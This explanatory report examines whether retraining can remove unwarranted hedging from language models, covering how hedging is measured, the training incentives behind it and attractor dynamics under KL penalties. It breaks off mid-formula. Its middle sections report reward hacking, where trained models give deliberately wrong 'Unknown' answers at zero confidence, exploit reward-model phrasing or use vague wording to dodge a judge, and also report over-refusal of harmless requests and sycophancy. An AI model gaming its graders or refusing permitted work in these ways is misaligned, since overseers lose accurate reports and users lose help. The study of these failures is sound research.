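# Can retraining remove hedging from language models?

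## What is hedging in a language model, and what would it mean to remove it?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Hedging means qualifying, softening or withholding an answer. The term comes from linguistics, and *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) traces it to Lakoff's work of 1975. The central cases are approximators such as "somewhat", which make the content of a claim less precise. Some linguists also count plausibility shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to the claim.

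A hedge can help the reader by marking an answer that deserves a second look. When the model gets an answer right nearly every time, a hedge only makes that answer less informative. Removing hedging should therefore mean removing only the useless hedges.

### Four forms of hedging

Take the question "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open to the public?" The answer is 1889. A model that hedges might reply in any of these ways:

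| Form | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Softened answer | "It may have been 1889." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| List of candidates | "It was 1887, 1889 or 1900." |
| Disclaimer or evasion | "Dates for historic buildings can vary, so please consult an official guide." |

A softened answer gives a single answer but states it less forcefully. An abstention gives no answer. A list of candidates may include the right answer but leaves the reader to pick it out. A disclaimer adds a general warning to an answer, while an evasion replaces the answer with a warning or another subject.

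Researchers do not always separate hedging from abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, cautious answers with a disclaimer, and replies that present several perspectives without preferring one. It also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer but then offers a guess anyway. Abstentions are easier to count under the narrower definition, in which the model gives no answer.

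The same hedge can have different causes. Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining into the question itself (ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anyone could know), the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. When the cause is a gap in knowledge, the remedy is training that ties hedging to the chance of error. Such training does little for a question with a missing detail, where the useful reply is a request for that detail. It also doesn't address over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program even though it has the information needed to answer.

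Some hedges that fall outside this scheme are courtesies. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) awards up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends", on the grounds that they make the other person less inclined to argue. A model trained on such scores could learn to soften claims it never gets wrong. Other hedges appear when a model discusses a particular subject. The online essay *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a document in which the AI company Anthropic reports "excessive uncertainty" in its model Claude Mythos Preview when users ask about the model's own experiences.

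Models may also hedge because they imitate the text they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues examined a popular collection of training text and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to accompany answers and expressions of certainty tended to accompany questions. They suggest that models may copy these habits rather than report any doubt of their own. Their experiments used OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier, so the suggestion needs testing on newer models, but it is a reason not to treat every "I think" as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

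### Warranted and unwarranted hedging

A hedge is warranted when the model is likely to be wrong, and unwarranted otherwise. Testing whether hedges are warranted requires many questions, because a single correct answer may be a lucky guess that still warranted a hedge.

For softened answers, the relevant property is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Measuring it requires assigning probabilities to hedging phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that draws on studies of how people read these phrases: "possible" means a probability of 40 to 55 per cent, "likely" 55 to 70, and "very likely" 80 to 90. If a model attaches "likely" to sixty answers and gets fifty-four of them right, or 90 per cent, its hedges are too strong and it should have used "very likely".

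Researchers usually measure abstention by coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of rejecting a question to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, and its best guess is right 90 per cent of the time on the 60 easy ones and 20 per cent of the time on the 40 hard ones. Abstaining is warranted only on the hard questions.

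| Behaviour | Easy answered | Hard answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Unwarranted abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 60 | 40 | 100% | 38 | 38% | 0 |
| Abstains on every hard question | 60 | 0 | 60% | 6 | 10% | 0 |
| Abstains on every hard question and half the easy ones | 30 | 0 | 30% | 3 | 10% | 30 |
| Abstains on half of each, at random | 30 | 20 | 50% | 19 | 38% | 30 |

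The model with 30 per cent coverage hedges in the way that retraining should correct. Good retraining would raise its coverage to 60 per cent and keep selective risk at 10 per cent. Crude retraining would raise coverage to 100 per cent, but wrong answers would increase from 3 to 38. Anyone who counted only abstentions would prefer the crude result, because they would fall from 70 to none.

Counting only wrong answers favours models that answer fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the rate of false statements without improving a single decision. In the last row of the table, random withholding halves the wrong answers but leaves selective risk unchanged. The paper compares a model that answers 5 per cent of questions, 99 per cent of them correctly, with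 one that answers 80 per cent, 90 per cent of them correctly. Over all questions, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05 per cent against 8) and the second gives more right ones (72 per cent against 4.95). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was surest about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare selective risk at equal coverage.

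Someone has to decide how likely an error must be before a hedge is warranted, because real questions do not fall into two neat groups. That decision sets the confidence threshold, which is the probability of being correct above which answering scores better than abstaining. The threshold rises with the penalty for a mistake. Any threshold between 20 and 90 per cent gives the same verdicts in the table.

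Current models can leave wrong answers unhedged while hedging right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Removing the detail cut coverage from 98.3 to 66.3 per cent and raised selective risk from 39.1 to 52.0 per cent. Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers carried no hedge, while 11.1 per cent of right answers carried one. Removing every hedge would still lose some information, because hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have reduced the number of hedges below what ordinary users would see.

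Eikema and colleagues call a hedge faithful when it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer over repeated attempts. They asked OLMo2 13B, an open model, who directed the film *Two of Us*. With an ordinary prompt, it named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When prompted to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson and added that it could not be absolutely certain. After training on faithful hedges, it named Bryan Elsley and called this "unlikely". The three different names suggest that the low estimate was fair. However, a model that repeated the same mistake every time would be faithful by this definition if it called its answer "certain", even though it would be badly calibrated.

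### How a model comes to be already trained

Retraining starts from a model that has been through several training stages, each of which can reward or punish hedging. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these stages.

Developers first train the model to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the actual next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt with the name and the dates of his two terms.

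Post-training is all the training that comes after text prediction. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of example replies. If the examples include "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to write those words.

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any reply. The language model then generates replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. At this stage researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Because the score covers the whole reply, a cautious tone can raise or lower it, as can the facts.

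A newer stage applies reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the final answer with the solution and assign the reward, so this stage doesn't need a model of human preferences. In the Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, this stage used only about 10,000 prompts, while the other stages used about a million example replies and about a million preference pairs.

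Reinforcement learning can push a model into odd behaviour that happens to score well, so developers usually add a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase, becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier version of the policy, usually the one this round of training started from. The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. Developers choose β, and the smaller it is, the further the reward can move the policy from the reference model.

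If the reference model already hedges, the KL penalty pulls the trained model towards hedging. Suppose the reference model can give only two responses to a question, abstaining with probability 0.9 and answering with probability 0.1. A policy that does each half the time has a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.51, while one that answers with probability 0.9 has a divergence of about 1.76. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by about 0.05 and 0.18 respectively, and the reward for answering has to offset that loss. Whether this pull makes hedging an attractor, a behaviour to which training returns the model after small disturbances, also depends on the reward.

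### Three grades of removal

"Removed" can mean several things, and experiments often establish only the weakest of them.

Local removal means that unwarranted hedging stops on prompts like those in the retraining data. If a developer retrains a model on trivia questions and it then answers new trivia questions firmly and correctly, the developer has shown local removal.

Removing hedging in general means that the model also stops hedging on new kinds of prompt, such as medical questions after training on trivia, or long conversations after training on single questions. Evidence from training models to hedge is mixed on how well such training generalizes. Eikema and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on two others. On their scale, 0.5 means that hedges bear no relation to the model's consistency and 1 means a perfect match. OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to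 0.78 on the set it had trained on, and from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77 on the others. But all three sets consist of short factual questions, and the researchers do not regard the new ones as strictly outside the training domain. Wen and colleagues report that researchers disagree about abstention. One group argues that the skill is independent of the task, while another found that it transfers poorly to new domains and models.

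Durable removal means that the hedging does not come back easily. A few examples, a short round of training on an unrelated task or a change in the instructions should not be enough to restore it. A natural comparison is the effort needed to teach the same hedging to a similar model that never had it. Good behaviour at the end of retraining cannot establish durability, because testing it requires trying to bring the hedging back.

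At every grade, the model must keep its warranted hedges. A model that answers everything with equal assurance fails because it has lost them along with the unwarranted ones.

### How researchers measure hedging

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "likely", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The count skips matches within three tokens after a negation but includes matches in quoted text. Even a careful count includes "could" both in "the date could be wrong", where it expresses doubt, and in "the tower could hold thousands", where it describes capacity. Cruder counts are less accurate. *VisionTrap* (2025), a study of unanswerable questions about images, classes "is" as a confident word, although it also occurs in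 "it is unclear", and reports 2,033 uses of it against 123 of "likely".

The phrases a designer excludes matter as much as those they include. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to extract the hedges from each sentence, and instructs it to skip phrases that mention dates, knowledge bases or historical records. That suits a study of reusable phrases, but it would miss a disclaimer about the limits of the model's records.

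Readers also differ over how much doubt a phrase conveys. In one example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people gave "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" confidence ratings from 45 to 65 out of 100. An unhedged statement that a meeting happened in South Carolina received ratings from 70 to 85.

To detect abstentions and refusals, many researchers search for exact phrases such as "I don't know" or "I cannot". This is quick and repeatable, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that it comes close to human judgement on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal. It works best on models that refuse in stock phrases. On a base model from the Gemma family, phrase matching found refusals in 0.4 per cent of replies, while LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, found them in 3.2 per cent. Phrase matching can also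 miss evasion entirely. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or omitting information, without any phrase of refusal. If a model learned new wording during retraining, phrase matching could miss its refusals and wrongly suggest that retraining had removed them.

Language models that are instructed to classify replies, called model judges, handle varied wording better but make their own errors. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked a detector that looks for stock phrases first and passes the remaining replies to a judge. The judge is instructed to count a reply as abstention if it answers each reading of an ambiguous question, so a list of candidate answers can count as abstention. On 100 replies, the detector found 43 abstentions and the majority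 of three human annotators found 33, with agreement on 84 replies. In most of the 13 false alarms, the judge had given too much weight to hedging language, sometimes in replies that ended with a definite answer. The researchers deliberately included many apparent errors in the sample, so agreement on ordinary replies may be higher. Overcounting abstentions still matters for retraining studies, because a model that drops a few cautious words could seem to abstain less while answering as many questions as before.

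Human scoring needs checking as well. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters first agreed on hedging with a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, scored the replies again and reached 1.0. On another measure, both raters had made the same mistake of marking requests for clarification mostly as incorrect answers. An audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them on questions with a missing detail. The models abstained on only 239 such questions in all, so without the audit, coverage on these questions would have been almost 100 per cent instead of 66.3.

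According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), most evaluations look at hedging language, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, so they can miss one form of hedging replacing another. If a model is asked when the tower opened and retraining changes its answer from "I don't know" to "It was 1887, 1889 or 1900", a count of abstention phrases falls to zero and coverage may appear complete, but the reader still doesn't know the year.

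## Which training incentives make models hedge, and which discourage it?

Training encourages a model to hedge when hedged responses score higher, on average, than unhedged ones. Some scores come from an answer key, and others come from people or models that judge the whole reply. One type of score can encourage hedging while the other discourages it in the same model.

### Why guessing pays when only right answers score

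Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring it earns roughly 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Because any guess with some chance of being right has this advantage, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

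Many of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to compare models work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but the scoring guide may still put "I don't know" below a "fair" reply that contains false statements.

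A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the confidence threshold. For a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer, the best choice depends on the penalty:

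| Penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues state the same rule in reverse, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold t. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

The invented model from the previous section, which is right on 90 per cent of 60 easy questions and 20 per cent of 40 hard ones, shows what happens over a whole test. These are its total scores for three ways of behaving:

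| Penalty λ | Never abstains | Abstains on hard questions | Abstains on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | −52 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | −280 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model that never abstains outscores one that abstains on the hard questions by eight points, one for each hard question it guesses correctly. Abstaining on the hard questions scores better once the penalty exceeds 0.25. Above a penalty of 9, answering even the easy questions loses points on average, so the best policy is to abstain on everything. A user who is content with easy answers that are right nine times in ten would consider those abstentions unwarranted. The scoring rule can therefore produce too much hedging as well as too little.

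Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state its confidence threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, no fallible model scores best under every penalty, because some penalties favor cautious models and others favor bold ones. Whether models follow a stated threshold is a separate question. They also want developers to change the established benchmarks instead of adding new tests for false statements, because one test that rewards abstention has little influence when many others punish it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, again concludes that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

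The argument is about which behaviour scores best, and training does not always produce that behaviour. A benchmark affects a model only when developers choose the version that scores highest or use the same marking rule as a reward. The argument is also mainly about whether to answer at all. If a grader checks only the year, "It may have been 1889" earns the full point, so right-or-wrong marking could teach a model to answer every question without removing its softening phrases.

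Post-training can also make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A well-calibrated base model still makes false statements. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But later training could use its probabilities to teach it which answers to hedge.

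A right-or-wrong reward ignores the model's stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small open models to answer questions and state their confidence as a number. One of the rewards was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a set of mathematics problems, this reward left the model more overconfident than the rewards that took confidence into account. It gave the model no incentive to correct its overconfidence, although it did not favour high confidence.

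### What human and model judges reward

Most replies have no answer key, so developers rely on judgements of the whole reply, which can penalise expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people who compare replies for preference training are biased against uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Both studies concern models that are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

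Even a mild bias can matter because of how a reward model turns choices into scores. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare a firm reply with a hedged but otherwise identical one, and choose the firm one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits this preference scores the firm reply about 0.41 higher. It may give the same bonus to firm replies that are false. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their prompt, so the bonus pushes the policy towards firmness at every step.

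Training with a reward model can make a particular phrase much more common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. The reward model's scores kept rising, while quality on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. A hedging phrase that a reward model scored highly could spread in the same way, whether or not the model being trained was uncertain.

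Judges can also favour hedges. One scoring guide, for example, gives points for courtesies such as "I think". Safety examples train models to refuse, and carelessly chosen ones also train them to refuse harmless requests.

Whether training encourages or discourages hedging therefore depends on the preference data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies from Dolci, an open collection of training data. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this training reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that sounded dangerous. By this report's standard the result is mixed, because the training removed some warranted refusals as well as some unwarranted ones. The researchers traced the drop in refusals of harmful requests to pairs in which the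 preferred reply complied with an unsafe request.

A small share of the training data can create such an incentive and set a model's tone. In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues chose a trait, such as overconfidence or conflict avoidance, and rewrote the example replies for 5 per cent of the prompts to display it. For another 5 per cent, they added preference pairs in which the preferred reply had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This produced each of the five traits they tried, although a deliberate signal may be cleaner than the accidental ones in ordinary data.

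Bhalla and colleagues group prompts by subject before comparing preferred and rejected replies, since an overall count of cautious replies would not show which requests the data teaches a model to refuse. If preferred replies contain more refusals than rejected ones, the difference might come from dangerous requests, where refusal is appropriate, or from ordinary requests for advice, where it is over-refusal. The same check would help with softened answers, because a preference for "perhaps" is useful on disputed questions but harmful on settled ones.

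### Does safety training make models cautious in general?

Training for good conduct may make models more cautious in areas that have little to do with safety. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured attitudes to risk in 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount invested and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar invested gained about 15 cents on average, so investing all $10 gave the highest expected return. Some models did this, while others invested little or nothing.

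Models with higher ratings for safety and ethics tended to take less risk. That correlation could reflect other differences between the models, so Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned five of them on examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2 to 8 per cent. The models remained cautious when prompted to be bolder. Heavily trained models also underestimated companies' investment plans when forecasting them from earnings call transcripts.

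The fine-tuning result is better evidence of cause than the comparison of 50 models, but it comes from only five. It is indirect evidence about hedging, because a model can say plainly that it will invest nothing. If the same caution extended to answering questions, a model might abstain at 60 per cent confidence when a wrong answer loses 1 point, even though answering would gain 0.2 points on average. Raising the reward for correct answers might then have less effect than the expected-score calculation predicts.

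### How models can use hedging to game a grader

Hedging can also earn reward by exploiting a weakness in the grader. For example, a grader that counts false statements can give a high score to a model that says very little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) studies this problem in models that write detailed descriptions of images. The researchers first used a judge model that gave each description a single overall score. The number of false details fell quickly during training, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more of what the images showed. The effect was strongest when the judge had no second description to compare.

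The alternative in *ClaimDiff-RL* is a judge that lists the differences between the model's description and a reference description, then checks each one against the image. The reward subtracts points for each error, and the designers can choose how much more a severe error costs than a minor one. Changing these weights had a clear effect:

| Relative cost of minor, moderate and severe errors | False details per image | Missing facts per image |
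|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for severe errors increased, the trained model made fewer false statements and withheld more true ones, as the expected-score argument predicts. The counts come from the same model that judged the descriptions during training, so they may miss errors that the trained model learned to make without being detected. Human experts confirmed 87 per cent of about 300 of the judging model's labels, so small differences between rows are less reliable than the overall trend.

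Descriptions can also avoid errors through vague wording. A model that can't tell whether a chair is red or brown may write "red or brown", and a judge that looks only for false claims finds none. The designers of *ClaimDiff-RL* guard against this in two ways. They instruct the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. They also multiply the reward by

exp(−c × number of vague phrases above a free allowance)

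The allowance grows with the length of the description, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were 0.2, three phrases above the allowance would cut the reward by about 45 per cent. The judge's instruction targets hedges that the image does not warrant, but the formula counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" whether or not they are justified. A description of a blurred photograph could therefore lose reward for expressing justified uncertainty. A zero-difference comparison earns only a neutral reward, because a full reward would favour descriptions that make no definite claims.

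A reward for accurate confidence can favor answers that are sure to be wrong. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. An uncertain model gets a score above 0 even when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. But if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, its score is 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they include abstentions that the grader marks as wrong.

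Adding a point for each right answer can remove the problem, provided that the charge for poor confidence is not too large. Here are the expected rewards on a question that the model has a 40 per cent chance of answering correctly:

| Reward | Honest attempt, confidence 0.4 | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier charge alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| One point for a right answer, minus twice the Brier charge | −0.08 | 0 |
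| One point for a right answer, minus the Brier charge | 0.16 | 0 |

Under the doubled charge, giving up pays whenever the chance of being right is below 50 per cent. Under the single charge, an honest attempt always pays more. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters. One set of questions required the model to combine facts from several texts, some of which the researchers had removed at random. Accuracy after training was as follows:

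| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, single Brier charge | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, doubled Brier charge | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier charge alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong. By the end of training, a model under this kind of reward might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply would score well on calibration, because the model claims no chance of being right and the grader marks it wrong. Only a comparison with the first row shows that the model could have answered many of these questions.

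The incentive did not always have an effect. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 39–53 per cent to almost zero. On another set, BigMath, it made hardly any difference, even though the model got only about a third of the hardest problems right and could have gained by giving up on many of them. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model learns to give up. They used models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may learn to do so more or less often.

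Their mathematical result sets two conditions for a safe reward. The highest expected reward available to the model must rise with its chance of being right, and the model must get that reward by stating its confidence honestly. The threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues leads to such rewards. If the model's stated confidence is treated as the threshold at which it switches between answering and abstaining, it can be scored at every possible threshold. A weighted average of these scores gives a reward that the model cannot increase by making deliberate errors. The single Brier penalty is one example.

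A safe reward can still have side effects. Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to state lower confidence, relative to their accuracy, than models trained on other safe rewards. On the harder mathematics set, the reward with the largest such imbalance also reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53.1 to 33.1 per cent. Although the theory guarantees that giving up earns no advantage, training may still fail to find the best policy.

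### What happens when only one incentive changes

A developer who wants less hedging has to find out which incentive produced it. Removing a harsh penalty for wrong answers may get the model to answer factual questions again, but it won't remove refusals learned from safety examples, an "I think" that raters found polite, or vague wording that a careless judge accepts.

Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with the overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word, which should be easier to correct. A single test could be enough, because dropping the word has little effect on other scores. Abstaining instead of guessing affects the score on every test that marks answers right or wrong, so one new test that rewards abstaining would have to compete with all of them. By the same logic, an "I think" that expresses no real doubt should be easier to remove than a habit of guessing.

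Correcting the reward model may not be enough, because training can then reinforce other patterns that it wrongly scores highly. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that marked down the patterns the counselling model had exploited. Training against the corrected reward model failed in the same way, mostly through different patterns. Adding penalties during training worked better, although the "Okay" habit kept growing until they added a penalty specifically for it.

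Training a model to change one behavior can also change related ones. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, its use of other kinds often fell too. Softened answers and abstentions may be linked in a similar way. If so, penalizing "perhaps" could also discourage the model from saying "I don't know" when that answer is warranted.

A habit learned earlier in training may also survive a change to the current reward. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) by subtracting a measure of it from the reward during preference training. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, and the preference data contained few clear examples of sycophancy. Even a strong penalty only returned sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training, while the model's general accuracy began to fall.

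## When is a learned behaviour an attractor, and how far can a new reward move it?

A habit that persists under a new reward, as sycophancy did in work by Bhalla and colleagues, might be called an "attractor", a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting points from which the system ends up in that state.

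Attractors and their basins depend on the rule of change. If the rule is to halve a number and add 2, a sequence starting from 10 runs 7, 5.5, 4.75 and approaches 4, and one starting from 0 runs 2, 3, 3.5 and also approaches 4. The same happens from any starting number, so 4 is an attractor and every number lies in its basin. If the rule is to double the number and subtract 4, then 4 still leads to 4, but 4.1 leads to 4.2, 4.4 and 4.8, moving further away each time. The number 4 is a fixed point under both rules, but halving makes it an attractor and doubling makes it a repeller.

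### Attractors in repeated generation

Some researchers look for attractors in text that models process repeatedly. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 copies of a model. Each copy had to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text it received. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line to predict a chain's final score from its initial score.

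Such a line works like the halving rule. With an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.5, applying the line repeatedly brings the score toward 4, which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is one minus the absolute value of the slope, which is 0.5 in this example. If the strength were 1, every text would end at the same score wherever it began.

By this measure, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest, with scores falling quickly towards zero, and the loose instruction to continue a text produced stronger attractors than the instruction to rephrase it. Fine-tuning moved some attractors towards shorter and more difficult writing than those of the base models. A straight line can be too simple, however, because it allows only one attractor. With two of the models, both from the Llama 3 family, positivity scores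 settled into two clusters.

Conversations between models can also settle into recurring patterns. Ko and Geiping (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. When the researchers converted the final replies into lists of numbers, each model's replies tended to occupy their own region. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did runs in which neither copy had a side to defend. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano's style shifted easily.

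The repeated runs are better evidence than Ko and Geiping's separation score, which exceeds 1 for every model. Their formula cannot produce a score below 1, because the distance it measures between two models' replies already includes the spread within each model's replies. Two models with identically scattered replies would score 2, and four of the eight models listed scored below 2.

An attractor can also be a cycle or a long drift to a common end state. Ko and Geiping cite work in which repeatedly paraphrased text ended up alternating between two versions. They also cite Anthropic's report that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a pattern described as a "spiritual bliss" state.

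All these studies track changes in text produced by an unchanged model. A chain of copies might remove the "may" from "It may have been 1889", but that would not show whether retraining can stop the model from writing "may" in the first place.

### Attractors of training

In training, the state is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its responses, and the rule is the training update for a particular objective. Hedging is an attractor if training on that objective restores it after something has reduced it. A developer could test this by lowering the hedging rate from 95 to 80 per cent by some other means, resuming the original training and checking whether the rate climbs back.

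*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which replies are either good or bad and an unreliable grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The outcome of training depends on J, the share of good replies that earn the reward minus the share of bad ones that do. On an easy question, the unhedged replies are the good ones. If the grader rewards 80 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the hedged ones, J is 0.5, so unhedged replies earn 0.5 more reward on average.

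The bad replies die out from any starting mixture when J is positive and take over when J is negative. When J is zero, training leaves any mixture unchanged. Reversing the sign of J therefore turns an attractor into a repeller. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose with training when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

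Whether a behaviour is an attractor of training depends on the objective, so changing the objective can remove the attractor. If hedging was an attractor because raters preferred hedged replies, it stops being one once unhedged replies earn more reward. The old preference then affects the new training only through the state it left the model in.

People also use "attractor" loosely for any stubborn habit, without naming a process that restores it. Some habits last only because nothing opposes them. For example, under a grader that checks only the year, J is zero for the "may" in "It may have been 1889", so the word can survive indefinitely. Other habits survive a reward that does oppose them. The KL penalty can tie the policy to a reference model that hedges, saturation can make the learning signal tiny, or training may never produce an unhedged reply for the reward to reinforce. Each of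 these obstacles requires a different calculation and remedy.

### How far a reward moves hedging against a KL penalty

Suppose that a model either hedges or does not, that hedging has probability p, and that an unhedged reply earns Δ more reward than a hedged one. The reference model hedges with probability p₀. Apart from a constant, the objective is

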